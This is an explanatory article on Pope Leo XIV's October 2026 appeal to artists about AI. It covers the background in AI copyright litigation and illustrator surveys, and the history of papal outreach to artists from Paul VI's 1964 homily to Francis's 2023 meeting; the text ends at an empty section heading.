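# Pope Leo XIV's October 2026 appeal to artists in the age of AI

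## What the pope asked for, and the background to it

On 2 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV spoke to about thirty artists and curators in the Consistory Hall of the Vatican's Apostolic Palace. The speech, Leo XIV's *To the Artists participating in the Meeting* (2026), is about 750 words long in English. Its central claim is that human art and machine output differ ontologically, meaning in what they are, whether or not anyone can see or hear the difference. The pope added that people urgently need to tell the two apart. He asked for a renewed alliance between the Church, artists and cultural institutions "for safeguarding what is human", and told those present that the Church needs them.

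Leo asked for an alliance with people who had already worked with the Church, rather than with a cross-section of the art world, and he began by thanking them for that work. Giuliano's essay for the art platform e-flux, *Does the Church Need Artists?*, identifies the guests as contributors to the Vatican's pavilions at the Venice Biennale, the large international art exhibition, and to other projects of the Vatican's culture department.

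### Leo XIV and his choice of name

Leo XIV was born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago in 1955 and took a degree in mathematics before entering the Order of Saint Augustine in 1977. He spent about half of his years as a priest in Peru. According to the Holy See's *Biography of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, he joined a mission at Chulucanas in 1985, then worked for a decade in Trujillo as a parish priest, church judge and teacher of future priests. He later headed the whole Augustinian order for twelve years before leading the Peruvian diocese of Chiclayo from 2014 to 2023. Pope Francis called him to Rome in 2023 to run the department for bishops and made him a cardinal the same year. On 8 May 2025 the cardinals elected him pope, the first from the United States and the first Augustinian.

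Before he became pope, Leo's work with culture was mostly incidental to his other duties. He led the Peruvian bishops' commission for culture and education from 2018. In October 2023 Pope Francis made him a member of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the department that organised the October 2026 meeting. But he joined seven departments that day, so the appointment is weak evidence of any special interest in art.

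Leo XIV made his interest in AI public two days after his election, when he explained his choice of name to the cardinals in a speech that the Holy See Press Office published as *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025). He said he had several reasons, but the main one was Leo XIII, pope from 1878 to 1903, who wrote the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* during the first great industrial revolution. Leo XIV saw AI as part of "another industrial revolution", with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

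*Rerum Novarum*, dated 15 May 1891, dealt with the condition of industrial workers. Giuliano writes that it responded to fast-growing cities, property in few hands, impoverished workers and the rise of trade unions. Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, but he also insisted on a living wage and workers' right to form associations. Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that many Catholics credit the letter with laying out the framework of the Church's modern social teaching. Leo XIV signed his own first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the human person in the time of AI, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*.

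In his October address to artists, Leo said little about work and pay, though his choice of name alone might have suggested he would. He did repeat a line from his visit to UNESCO a week earlier, that nobody can promote culture without improving the lives of the people who work in it. But he didn't mention copyright, consent or fees, and spoke mainly about what art is.

### How much authority a papal speech carries

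Popes produce many texts, and Catholics do not owe all of them the same deference. The Vatican's website sorts Leo's texts by type, including encyclicals, homilies, letters and messages (Holy See, 2025), but it does not rank them by authority.

The usual starting point for judging the authority of a pope's statement is *Lumen Gentium*, the document on the Church that the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide assembly of bishops, adopted in 1964. A pope's teaching has the most authority on the rare occasions when he solemnly defines a doctrine for all Catholics, which the Church holds to be free from error. No papal text about art or AI has anything close to that authority. Catholics owe the pope's other teaching a "religious submission of mind and will", which is a serious duty but not the assent of faith. The council wrote that how much a pope means to commit himself on a point has to be judged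 from the character of the document, how often he repeats the point, and his manner of speaking.

An encyclical is a formal letter of teaching that popes address to the bishops and often to everyone else. It is among the most authoritative documents a pope writes in the ordinary course of his office. Pius XII wrote in 1950 that once a pope has deliberately settled a disputed question in such a document, theologians may no longer treat it as open.

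A homily is a sermon at Mass. It is also teaching, but the occasion and the day's readings shape it, and few popes use one to settle a question. The best-known papal sentence about artists, Paul VI's "We need you" of 1964, comes from a homily. A message is a written text for a particular group or event, such as the pope's annual message for the Church's day of social communications. An address is a speech to visitors. Popes give several in a normal week, often with drafting help from the relevant Vatican department, and mostly use them to encourage, thank and remind their listeners.

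On the day of the meeting, the pope's account on X carried a shortened version of his argument, which Scribner (2026) quoted at length in the Axios article *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"*. Such a post is best read as an extract from the speech. It reaches far more people than the speech does but adds nothing to the speech's authority.

The October address ranks low on this scale, but part of its argument draws on an encyclical. When Leo said that algorithms lack the spark of the human, he was drawing on paragraph 122 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and he quoted its words that authentic culture and art "preserve this spark". He cited nothing for the sentence on the ontological difference, so within the speech that claim has only his own authority to support it.

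The duty of submission also depends on the subject, since it covers faith and morals. How software makes a picture is a question of fact, so a Catholic who thinks the pope has the technology wrong is not defying any doctrine. His claim about what art is seems harder to classify, because it draws on a view of the human person that the Church certainly teaches, but the Church has no binding definition of art.

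### The department behind the meeting

"Dicastery" is the Vatican's word for a ministry. Pope Francis created the Dicastery for Culture and Education in 2022 by merging the Vatican's council for culture with its office for Catholic education. One half of the department oversees Catholic schools and universities around the world. The other handles the Church's dealings with the arts, the sciences and cultural heritage, and is responsible for the Holy See's pavilion in Venice. The dicastery's prefect, or head, is Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, a Portuguese biblical scholar and published poet.

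The department has no authority over artists and cannot regulate AI. It can commission work, lend its name and buildings, and invite people to Rome. If the alliance is to become anything practical, most of it will probably have to come from this office in one of those forms.

### Artists and AI companies by autumn 2026

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned in existing works, called its training data. An image generator is generative AI that makes pictures, usually from a written request. Leo had the training data in mind when he spoke of "millions of images created by others".

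Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, for copyright infringement. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that three days before the address, a US magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over Midjourney's training data. The company must copy all the images and video used to train five generations of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026) reports that Midjourney has in turn demanded that the studios disclose how they use AI internally.

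For working artists, the dispute is about consent and income. In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, published a survey of 549 illustrators. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, an article for a Brazilian comics site, that 46% of them had lost at least one job because the client chose AI instead. He gives the rise since 2025 as 14%. This must mean percentage points, from about 32%, because the Beijing newspaper 新京报 puts the earlier figure in the thirties in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). More than half of the illustrators said their income had fallen over the past twelve months, and clients had hired 36% of them to copy an AI-generated picture.

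98% of respondents wanted AI companies to be required to ask permission before training on copyrighted images. About as many favoured labels on AI content, which is probably the most concrete way to act on the pope's wish to tell human and AI work apart.

These numbers come from a campaign questionnaire, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*. The association opened it with a list of harms, including reduced fees and style imitation, and told illustrators that it wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. People with a grievance therefore had more reason to fill it in. A survey by Britain's Association of Photographers has the same weakness, but its response rate is known. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 of an estimated 3,000 members answered, and 58% of those had lost work. Even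 if no other members had lost work, that would be about 12% of the membership. Strangely, the same respondents reported fewer commissions but incomes 10% higher than a year before.

Better evidence comes from what artists do. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their work, much of it based on existing franchises such as Pokémon. Illustrators who drew the franchises with the largest influx of AI pictures cut their uploads by more than others did. Those more exposed to AI also drew for more franchises and avoided the tags that AI pictures tended to carry. Fewer uploads do not necessarily mean lower earnings, however. Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, argues that early data for the arts as a whole show an industry reorganising itself around AI, with no collapse in artistic work.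 Total work in the arts can hold steady even while illustrators, whose product is the easiest for a generator to replace, lose commissions.

The lawsuits are about copying and whether the law excuses it. A judge can decide them without any view on what art is, so the pope's claim, even if correct, would not win the artists their case. The oldest class action against makers of image generators dates from January 2023, when a group of artists led by the cartoonist Sarah Andersen sued in California. It now has four defendants: Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. On 28 September 2026, four days before the address, Judge William Orrick gave the artists more time for their expert reports, over Stability AI's objection. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), a summary by a commercial site that tracks such cases, gives the new timetable.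 At a hearing on 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the case began, the judge will consider whether the named artists may sue on behalf of all artists in their position, and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. Orrick said he did not expect to grant further delays, but there is no trial date.

The companies' main defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt raised it again on 12 October 2026 in a suit over about 104,000 car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that the companies also argue in their motions that the claims come too late and that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look".

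Courts have so far ruled for both copyright owners and AI developers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from its competitor Westlaw. The decision favors copyright owners, but its reach is uncertain. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* adds that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in such cases almost at once. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* explains that a judge had dismissed a 3D artist's suit accusing Meta of stripping copyright information from works used in training, but left room for a corrected complaint.

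In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images lost its copyright case against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025. During the trial, Getty dropped its complaint about how the model was trained because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom. The judge found that the finished model does not contain copies of the photographs. Getty was due to challenge the result in the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal would leave some of the British questions open whatever the outcome.

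## Paul VI and the artists, 1964 to 1973

In October 2026, Leo XIV quoted a homily that Paul VI preached in the Sistine Chapel on 7 May 1964, then told his guests that the Church needs them. Paul VI, pope from 1963 to 1978, was trying to end the Church's quarrel with artists. For decades, popes had mostly ignored or condemned the art of their own time.

### The quarrel with modern art

How old the quarrel is depends on what counts as the break. Popes hired the best artists of their day until Urban VIII, who gave the sculptor Bernini a free hand in Rome and died in 1644. According to the American magazine Time, this patronage gradually declined, and by 1900 most official religious art had become "gaudy plaster piety". A BBC radio programme discussed in Church Times dated the start to 1910, when Pius X made clergy and religious teachers swear an oath against Modernism. But the oath dealt with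 theology, not painting, so 1910 seems a doubtful date for a quarrel about art.

When Pius XI opened a new picture gallery at the Vatican in October 1932, he publicly attacked "so-called modern art", which he said caricatured and profaned sacred things. According to *Vatican Picture Gallery* (1932), a short report in the New Zealand newspaper Northern Advocate, he thought artists who claimed to be searching for something new were merely showing that they couldn't or wouldn't learn. He wanted churches to exclude their work.

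Pius XII's 1947 encyclical *Mediator Dei* was milder. In it, he gave modern art "free scope" in the service of worship, provided it avoided both extreme realism and excessive symbolism. A few lines later, he condemned recent works that seemed to him a "distortion and perversion of true art", in a passage that The Catholic Thing's *The Art of Faith* (2010) reprints. Time's *Provided* reports that he welcomed 300 artists and art authorities from 23 countries about three years after the encyclical.

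Churches that took up the offer of free scope could face opposition from church authorities. Around 1939 the French priest Pierre Couturier began commissioning work for a new church at Assy in the Alps from what Time's *Removal at Assy* (1951) calls the "best and most extreme moderns he could find". In April 1951 the local bishop ordered the removal of the sculptor Germaine Richier's crucifix. A year later Pius XII (1952), in *Discorso di Sua Santità Pio PP. XII agli espositori della VI Quadriennale*, told exhibitors from a large Rome art show that popes had always made art a collaborator in their mission, "within due limits". Less than three months later, the Holy Office, the Vatican's office for doctrine, ordered bishops everywhere to clear their churches of "depraved or deformed" images.

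The Vatican was no warmer toward the Venice Biennale. Time's *Venice v. the Vatican* quotes a Vatican critic who complained that at one Biennale a wooden bowl passed for sculpture and tangled wires for statues. A painting of Christ as a skeleton offended the Vatican even more.

Many Catholics disagreed with Rome about this. A society of friends of Christian art formed in Milan in 1912 to stir up interest in modern religious art, and a journal followed a year later, as the Vatican Museums' curator Forti recounts in *Oltre l'umano autentico, il religioso, il divino, il cristiano*. According to First Things' *When Rome Policed Art*, the Belgian Expressionists tried to reconcile modern art with the Church's taste, and prominent Catholic intellectuals encouraged such efforts. Henri Matisse designed an entire chapel for nuns at Vence, in the south of France, which opened in 1951. Modern art did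 get into some churches, and the main thing its Catholic supporters lacked was a pope's support.

Giovanni Battista Montini, the future Paul VI, sympathized with artists long before his election. He admired the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain and knew the painters Chagall, Rouault and Severini. Antonio Paolucci, then director of the Vatican Museums, wrote in the museums' *Paul VI and the Artists* (2014) that Montini was inclined to pessimism and expected any attempt to heal the rift between the Church and artists to be difficult and extremely risky. De Caro's *L'estetica di Paolo VI e il progetto di nuova evangelizzazione degli artisti* (2016) traces Montini's theory of art to manuscripts from the first decades of the twentieth century. In 1956, as archbishop of Milan, he visited a gallery of contemporary sacred art in the city and said that one could be reconciled with modern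 art there.

### The homily of 7 May 1964

Paul VI had been pope for less than a year when he preached to artists on the feast of the Ascension. The Vatican Museums' *La Collezione d'Arte Moderna e Contemporanea dei Musei Vaticani* lists those present as the Italian association Mass of the Artists, with its founder Ennio Francia, and many painters, architects, sculptors, writers, musicians, singers, actors and directors.

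*«Messa degli Artisti» nella Cappella Sistina* (1964) is the text of Paul VI's homily. He began by trying to put his listeners at ease. He said this was perhaps the first time artists had come to the pope, then corrected himself, saying they had come for centuries but the two sides had lost touch. Pius XII had also received artists before him. A papal Mass just for artists was new, and Paul VI compared them to people coming out from behind the scenes.

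Paul VI said he needed artists because a pope has to preach, which means making an invisible world accessible, understandable and even moving, and artists are masters of that. Leo XIV's quotation stops there. Paul VI went on to say that a good teacher of logic or mathematics makes a difficult subject clear, while an artist can make the world of the spirit accessible and still leave it mysterious. He used the German word *Einfühlung*, usually translated as empathy, for the ability to grasp through feeling what thought alone would not reach. Without artists, he said, his ministry would stammer, and priests would have to become artists themselves.

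Taken alone, this is an argument from art's usefulness to preaching. It doesn't define art, so a machine that made equally moving pictures might serve just as well. But near the end of the homily, Paul VI added the condition of sincerity, which would be harder for a machine to meet.

He then said that the Church and the artists had never broken off their friendship but had spoiled it a little, as relatives do. He asked permission to be frank and told the artists that they had wandered off to drink at other fountains. He granted that they were entitled to express other things, but said these were no longer the Church's.

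Paul VI complained more sharply about the treatment of human beings in art. He said it wounded him to see artists intent on work that offended the Church as guardian of "the complete definition of man", of human soundness and stability. Giuliano reads this as unease about forms that seemed to threaten the integrity of the human. That reading fits, but Paul VI named no artist or style, and he didn't mention distorted bodies or abstraction, though his listeners would probably have thought of both. He also accused artists of cutting art off from life and of speaking a language of Babel that nobody understood, often not even the artists themselves. He said that art ought to be intuitive, easy and happy, and that theirs was not always so.

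Paul VI followed the complaint with a longer confession. He admitted that the Church had made imitation the first rule for people whose work is to create. It had told them to conform to its style, keep to its tradition and follow its masters, with no way out. "We have sometimes put a cloak of lead on you," he said, "forgive us!" His plea directly follows the image of the cloak, so he apologised most clearly for the imposed styles.

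Paul VI said the Church had abandoned the artists too. It had not explained its beliefs to them, let them into the "secret cell" where God's mysteries make people leap for joy, or made them its pupils, friends or partners in conversation. As a result, he said, the artists who kept working for the Church had produced docile, laboured work that the Church found unsatisfying.

He also confessed that the Church had resorted to substitutes: works of little merit and little cost, and "oleography". Oleographs are cheap, mass-produced colour prints made to look like oil paintings. His excuse was that the Church had lacked the money to do anything great or new. More than half a century before image generators, a pope already regretted that the Church had replaced artists with cheap mechanical pictures.

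He then proposed that the Church and artists make peace, saying, "We must become allies again." The Church, he said, must ask artists for everything they were capable of and allow them a free and powerful voice, within the purposes that art and worship share. Artists must come to the Church for their themes and sometimes for inspiration. He was offering them more freedom in style and expression than in subject.

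Paul VI added that the Church had already signed its half of the agreement in the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the liturgy, adopted in December 1963, and was waiting for the artists to sign theirs. The Council declared that the Church had never made one style its own, and it gave contemporary art "free scope" in worship, a phrase Pius XII had used. It also told bishops to remove works that offended religious feeling through depraved forms or mediocrity. The terms of the pact were therefore less of a break with the 1940s and 1950s than Paul VI suggested, and his apology was the bigger change.

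He ended by saying what a Mass for artists requires. Artists need religious instruction, because nobody may simply invent a religion. They need a workshop, meaning the technique to do things well, though he left the details to them, including any novelty. They also need sincerity, by which he meant a voice drawn from the depths of the soul, without any stage costume.

### The Council's message and the word "alliance"

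The Council closed on 8 December 1965 with a series of short messages to different groups, including rulers, workers and the young. The one to artists, *Address of Pope Paul VI to Artists* (1965), has fewer than 300 words. In it, Paul VI tells artists that "The Church has long since joined in alliance with you" and pleads with them not to let so fruitful an alliance break.

Paul VI (1965) uses *alleanza* in the Italian text of the message, but he had already used the word in the homily nineteen months earlier, when he called the liturgy constitution a great act of the "new alliance with the artist". In Italian, *nuova alleanza* is also the ordinary name for the New Covenant, the bond between God and humanity that Christians believe Christ established. People hearing the homily at Mass could hardly have missed the echo, which is lost in the English word "alliance". An earlier pope may also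 have used the word when speaking of artists, though in 1952 Pius XII used the more modest "collaborator".

The two texts also describe the alliance differently. The 1964 homily said that the Church and artists had to become allies again, while the 1965 text treated them as allies already and placed the danger in the future. Leo XIV gave no source for the word "alliance" in 2026, but his wish to "renew" one sounds closer to the homily, the only text by Paul VI that he quoted.

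The Council's message is warm, but it sets more conditions and contains no apology. Paul VI told artists that they were the Church's friends if they were "friends of genuine art". He asked them not to refuse to put their talents at the service of divine truth, to keep their hands "pure and disinterested", and to avoid passing tastes and "strange or unbecoming expressions". The message also says that the world needs beauty if it is not to sink into despair. This reason for valuing artists doesn't depend on preaching, so it includes artists who never go to church.

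### The collection of 1973

The Vatican owned very little modern art in 1964. Time reports that the Vatican had once opened two galleries of late nineteenth- and twentieth-century work without a ceremony or announcement. They held works by 19 Italians and five Frenchmen, whom Time described as "all on their very best behavior".

Pasquale Macchi, Paul VI's private secretary, spent the nine years after the homily gathering a collection of modern religious art. According to the Vatican Museums, he approached public and private institutions, met artists, collectors and artists' heirs in person, and brought together about 900 works, with Germany and France especially well represented. The Holy See spent none of its own money on them. On 23 June 1973, at the end of his tenth year as pope, Paul VI inaugurated the Collection of Modern Religious Art in the Borgia apartments and the rooms beneath the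 Sistine Chapel. It opened to the public on 21 November.

Estimates of its size vary. *Religion and Art Allies* (1973), a report by the Catholic news service NC, counted more than 600 works on display in 55 rooms. John Paul II (1999) spoke of more than 700 donated works. The museums' own figures, 542 works on show by 260 artists, are probably the best. The Vatican newspaper printed all the artists' names the next day, including Picasso, Braque, Chagall, Dalí, Ernst, Gauguin and Klee.

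Most of the works were figurative and almost all had religious themes, but *Religion and Art Allies* picks out some that the Vatican would probably not have hung ten years earlier. A Brazilian painter's "On the Way to the (Second Vatican) Council" shows a portly bishop in red robes strolling through a dreamlike landscape. In another picture, three monks climb their monastery stairs above a floor littered with carnival debris.

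In his speech at the opening, *Discorso di Paolo VI in occasione dell'inaugurazione della Collezione di Arte Religiosa* (1973), Paul VI was kinder to modern artists than he had been nine years before. He denied that contemporary art bore only the marks of madness, passion and arbitrary abstraction. He said the modern artist looks for his subjects within himself and for that very reason is often "eminently human". In his view, many artists had replaced aesthetics with psychology, which could be dangerous and disconcerting but more often let them reach the spirit. In 1964 he had treated difficult modern art as a failure to communicate, but he now thought the Church was obliged to study it because it showed the soul of the age. He said the artist was, in his own way, "Prophet and Poet" of the people of today.

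He also limited the collection to art with a religious subject or intention that the artist had freely chosen. He deliberately excluded art made for worship, even though the pact of 1964 had been about such art. A museum could show a disturbing crucifix without anyone having to pray in front of it, so the collection avoided the problem that had arisen at Assy. Paul VI still hoped that the museum would encourage a new artistic tradition, a "springtime" of religious art after the Council. Three years later, in a speech to a seminar on American art, Paul VI (1976) still rejected the idea that the Christian mysteries no longer inspired modern artists, and said this was why he had made room for the collection.

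Critics were divided. The Italian and foreign press praised the high standard of the works, according to the museums' own history. *Religion and Art Allies* calls the new museum "breath-taking" but concedes, as some critics had already said, that the major artists' very best works were missing. In 1975 the art critic Robert Hughes published *Labyrinth of Kitsch*, an article on the museum, in the journal *Theology Today*. When nine of the works went to New York in 1983 for an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum, a reviewer for The New York Review of Books suggested that they might be the best of an "interminable and depressing" series of galleries.

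Much of this is because Macchi could show only donated works, and few owners give away a painter's best picture. Donations continued, and in 1980 Matisse's son Pierre gave works connected with the chapel at Vence, which have had their own room since 2011. *50 Years of Vatican Museums' Modern & Contemporary Collection* (Castellano Lubov, 2023) puts the total at about 9,000 works.

### The terms of the bargain

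Paul VI offered artists an apology, freedom from prescribed styles, a religious education and, from 1973, a place for their art on the walls between Raphael's rooms and the Sistine Chapel, but he did not offer them work. In 1964 he raised the question of practical measures but put it aside, saying that feelings were enough for that day. In 1973 he was pleased to report that the project had taken no money from the Holy See's strained budget or its charity funds. Unlike the Renaissance popes, who had paid their artists, he thanked his for donations.

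In return, Paul VI wanted artists to take religious themes from the Church and learn its teaching well enough to handle them. He also wanted them to make themselves understood and to give up whatever he thought degraded human beings. By 1973 he had relaxed these last two demands, at least for art in a museum.

It is hard to say how many artists countersigned, because the donors included collectors and heirs as well as living artists, whom Paul VI thanked first. Gauguin had died in 1903 and Klee in 1940, so the presence of their work in the collection is evidence only of its owners' goodwill towards the Church.

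## From John Paul II's letter to Francis's prison pavilion, 1999 to early 2025

The next big papal approach to artists came from John Paul II, who was elected in 1978 and had written poems and plays. In 1984 he named the Renaissance painter Fra Angelico patron of artists, and on Easter Sunday, 4 April 1999, he signed an open letter to artists. His successor, Benedict XVI, later described it as the first letter a pope had written directly to them. Vatican Information Service's *John Paul II* (1999) reports that Cardinal Paul Poupard, head of the Vatican's council for culture, presented the letter to the press on 23 April and said the pope had included reflections on his own life as a poet and dramatist.

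### John Paul II's letter, 1999

Pope John Paul II (1999) addressed his *Letter of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to Artists* to everyone who was searching for "new 'epiphanies' of beauty", whether or not they believed in God. He starts from the first page of the Bible, where God makes the world and finds it good. He writes that a person who makes something mirrors God as Creator.

He immediately limits the comparison by distinguishing two Polish words. A *stwórca*, or creator, brings something out of nothing, which only God can do. A *twórca*, or craftsman, gives form and meaning to something that already exists. Every human artist is a craftsman in this sense, however original. God passes on a "spark" of his wisdom to the artist, but the distance between them remains infinite.

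For John Paul, human artists also start from what already exists. This complicates one of Leo XIV's complaints in 2026, that machines work from "millions of images created by others", because borrowing alone can't then distinguish artists from software. John Paul's account offers two better distinctions. The human craftsman gives the material meaning and does so as a being made in God's image. A work of art also discloses its author, so other people can come to know the artist's inner life through it. Anyone who thinks software has no inner life could use that second point to argue against machine art, though John Paul did not make that argument himself.

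John Paul II separates artistic skill from virtue. Everyone has the task of making a masterpiece of their own life, he says, but only some people are artists, and the ability to make good objects is not evidence of a person's moral character. The two are still connected, because artists put themselves into what they make. He also thinks that artists owe something to society and shouldn't let empty glory, cheap popularity or profit drive them.

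John Paul gives essentially the same reason as Paul VI for why the Church needs art, but he is more specific about which artists it needs. He names writers and makers of images, then musicians, then architects, who had rebuilt places of worship after the Second World War.

Then he asks whether art needs the Church, admitting that the question may seem like a provocation. He answers that artists look for the hidden meaning of things, and that religion is where people ask the most vital questions about themselves. He thinks Christianity has a special advantage because it teaches that God became a visible human being. But he also grants that Greek, Roman and Eastern artists found inspiration in other religions, so his argument shows at most that religion is good for art. John Paul concludes only that abandoning the Gospel would be an "impoverishment" for art, which is a weaker claim than that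 art needs the Church.

John Paul describes a much smoother relationship than Paul VI did. He credits Paul VI with calling for a "new alliance" but leaves out his 1964 apology, and he describes a dialogue that has continued "unbroken" for two thousand years. He attributes the modern separation to a humanism without God and to artists' fading interest in religious subjects. But he is more relaxed about disturbing art than Paul VI was in 1964. He writes that even artists who explore the worst of evil give voice to a universal desire for redemption.

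John Paul asked all artists to rediscover art's religious depth, and Christian artists in particular to declare through their work that Christ has redeemed the world. The main follow-up was a celebration for artists in St Peter's Basilica during the Holy Year of 2000. John Paul II (2000), in *Address of John Paul II for the Jubilee Celebration for Artists*, said it was time to return to the "fruitful alliance". This time he spoke mostly to believers. He said the alliance presumed that Christian artists lived their faith deeply, and he urged them to practise the "art" of holiness, which he compared to sculpting the stone of one's own heart.

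### Benedict XVI in the Sistine Chapel, 2009

Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, invited artists to Rome for the tenth anniversary of John Paul II's letter and the forty-fifth of Paul VI's homily. Two months before the meeting, Vatican Radio's *Pope Seeks to Restore Alliance between Art and Faith* (2009) presented it as another attempt to achieve what Paul VI had called for.

The Vatican chose the guests for this meeting more systematically than for any of the others. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione dell'Incontro del Santo Padre Benedetto XVI* (2009), the council for culture sent about 500 invitations. A commission with expert advisers sorted the candidates into five groups: painting and sculpture, architecture, literature and poetry, music and song, and a mixed group that included cinema, theatre, dance and photography. It chose mainly by artistic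 standing, but also sought a range of countries, cultures and religions. Catholic News Agency (2009) reported that about 250 artists came. The programme included a visit to Paul VI's collection of modern art the afternoon before. The drinks company Martini & Rossi, the only sponsor, paid for two receptions.

Pope Benedict XVI's 21 November speech, *Meeting with Artists*, focused on beauty. He thought that people were losing hope and trust in one another, and asked what could restore them if not beauty. Citing Plato, he said that genuine beauty gives a person a healthy "shock". It pulls people out of resignation and routine, and even makes them suffer, but in doing so it opens their eyes and sets them moving again. Because it draws people beyond themselves, it can become a path to God, which theologians call the *via pulchritudinis*, the way of beauty.

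False beauty does the opposite. It dazzles people, traps them within themselves and stirs the desire to possess and dominate. Eventually this beauty turns into indecency, transgression or "gratuitous provocation".

All Art News' *Pope Benedict Meets Artists from Around the World in the Sistine Chapel* (2009), a Reuters report, quotes the pope as saying that contemporary beauty was often "illusory and deceitful". This is a little broader than the Italian original, *Incontro del Santo Padre Benedetto XVI con gli artisti nella Cappella Sistina* (2009), in which he spoke of the beauty *che viene propagandata* ("that is promoted" or "advertised"). He may have had advertising in mind as much as art. Still, conservative critics of contemporary art usually object to transgression and provocation for its own sake, and some of his guests must have heard the same complaint in his speech.

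Benedict quoted Paul VI's "We need you" at length but, like John Paul, left out the plea for forgiveness. In his retelling, Paul VI had invited both sides to examine what had disturbed the friendship and to take responsibility for renewing it. Benedict asked the artists to be heralds of hope and not to fear a dialogue with believers, and assured them that faith would take nothing away from their genius. Although he spoke severely about false beauty, he asked little of the artists and did not, for example, request religious subjects.

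### The first Venice pavilions

The council for culture had said in 2009 that the dialogue would have to develop in stages. The most visible later stage was the Holy See's first pavilion at the Venice Biennale, which opened in 2013. Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, who had organised the 2009 meeting as the council's president, was also behind the pavilion. According to Vatican Radio's *Holy See to exhibit for first time at Venice's Biennale Arts Festival* (2013), he wanted to rebuild an "interrupted dialogue". That description fits poorly with John Paul's view of the dialogue as unbroken, but it is closer to the historical record.

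Ravasi's team talked to about a dozen artists and commissioned three contributions on the opening chapters of Genesis. Catholic Herald's *Vatican commissions art for exhibition* describes the plan. The Milanese group Studio Azzurro would make an interactive video installation on creation. The Czech photographer Josef Koudelka would show 18 photographs on "de-creation", or destruction. The painter Lawrence Carroll would address "re-creation" in a group of works, including a frozen painting that melts and refreezes.

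Ravasi said that the works were not overtly religious, and News Sniffer's *Church Plans Art Pavilion at Biennale* notes that he had not required liturgical art, which is made for use in worship. The bigger novelty was that the Vatican was commissioning new work, whereas Paul VI had filled his museum with gifts.

The project cost €750,000. Francis had been pope for only a few months, and The Independent's *Come and Holy See it* doubted whether the initiative would continue, since he had shown no particular interest in liturgical art or music. But a second pavilion, on the beginning of John's Gospel, followed in 2015, and Vatican Radio (2015) stressed that sponsors had covered all the costs.

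The Holy See also took part in the Biennale's architecture exhibition. In 2018 it had ten architects build chapels on the island of San Giorgio Maggiore, and in 2023 it showed a garden overseen by the Portuguese architect Álvaro Siza. Arquitectura Viva's *Opera aperta* interprets this as a shift under Francis from chapels that were still signature buildings and unabashed propaganda for the faith to something quieter.

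### Francis's meeting with artists, 2023

On 23 June 2023, Francis received about 200 artists in the Sistine Chapel for the fiftieth anniversary of Paul VI's collection. They included the musician Caetano Veloso, the film director Ken Loach, the sculptor Anish Kapoor and the architect Jean Nouvel, according to Wallpaper's *Pope Francis to the world's creatives* (2023).

The American photographer Andres Serrano, whose presence Winfield (2023) reported for the Associated Press, drew the most attention of any guest. His best-known picture, from 1987, shows a crucifix submerged in urine, and many Christians consider it the standard example of blasphemous art. Artdaily's *Pope hosts artists in Sistine Chapel, even some who attracted controversy* quotes him afterwards as surprised by the invitation and "even more surprised" that the pope gave him a thumbs-up. He took it as a sign that the Church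 understood he was a Christian artist.

Pope Francis (2023), in *Audience with artists participating in the meeting organized for the 50th anniversary*, borrowed two comparisons from the theologian Romano Guardini. The artist is like a child, because children are spontaneous and artists bring something "new and unprecedented" into the world. Francis supported this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that the ability to begin something new is the hallmark of humanity. The artist is also like a visionary, who sees both far ahead and beneath the surface.

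Francis used the second comparison to give artists a social task. He said that, like the biblical prophets, they confront people with uncomfortable things and criticise false myths, consumerism and the schemes of the powerful. He called them "critical consciences", recommended irony to them, and said that art must never work as an anaesthetic. He considered them allies in several causes: the defence of human life, social justice, concern for the poor, the environment and human fraternity. Paul VI had mainly meant art for the Church when he spoke of becoming allies again, but artists could share all of Francis's causes without making religious art.

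Francis still set out a theory of beauty at some length. He urged artists to reject "artificial, skin-deep beauty", which he compared to makeup and said served economic mechanisms that create inequality. He said the mark of true beauty is harmony, in which different things form a unity and remain different. He contrasted this with uniformity and with a globalisation that "standardizes everything". Leo XIV raised much the same worry when he warned about homogenization three years later.

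Francis made his only direct request at the end. He asked the artists not to forget the poor, who also need beauty and usually have no voice, and to become interpreters of their "silent plea".

The organisers mainly wanted to talk. Bishop Paul Tighe of the Dicastery for Culture and Education said that the Vatican had to take into account how artists see the world. He also hoped it would take part in more secular events, such as literary festivals (Diocese of Gary, *Artists, like prophets, must share truth for a better world, pope says*, 2023).

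### The prison on Giudecca, 2024

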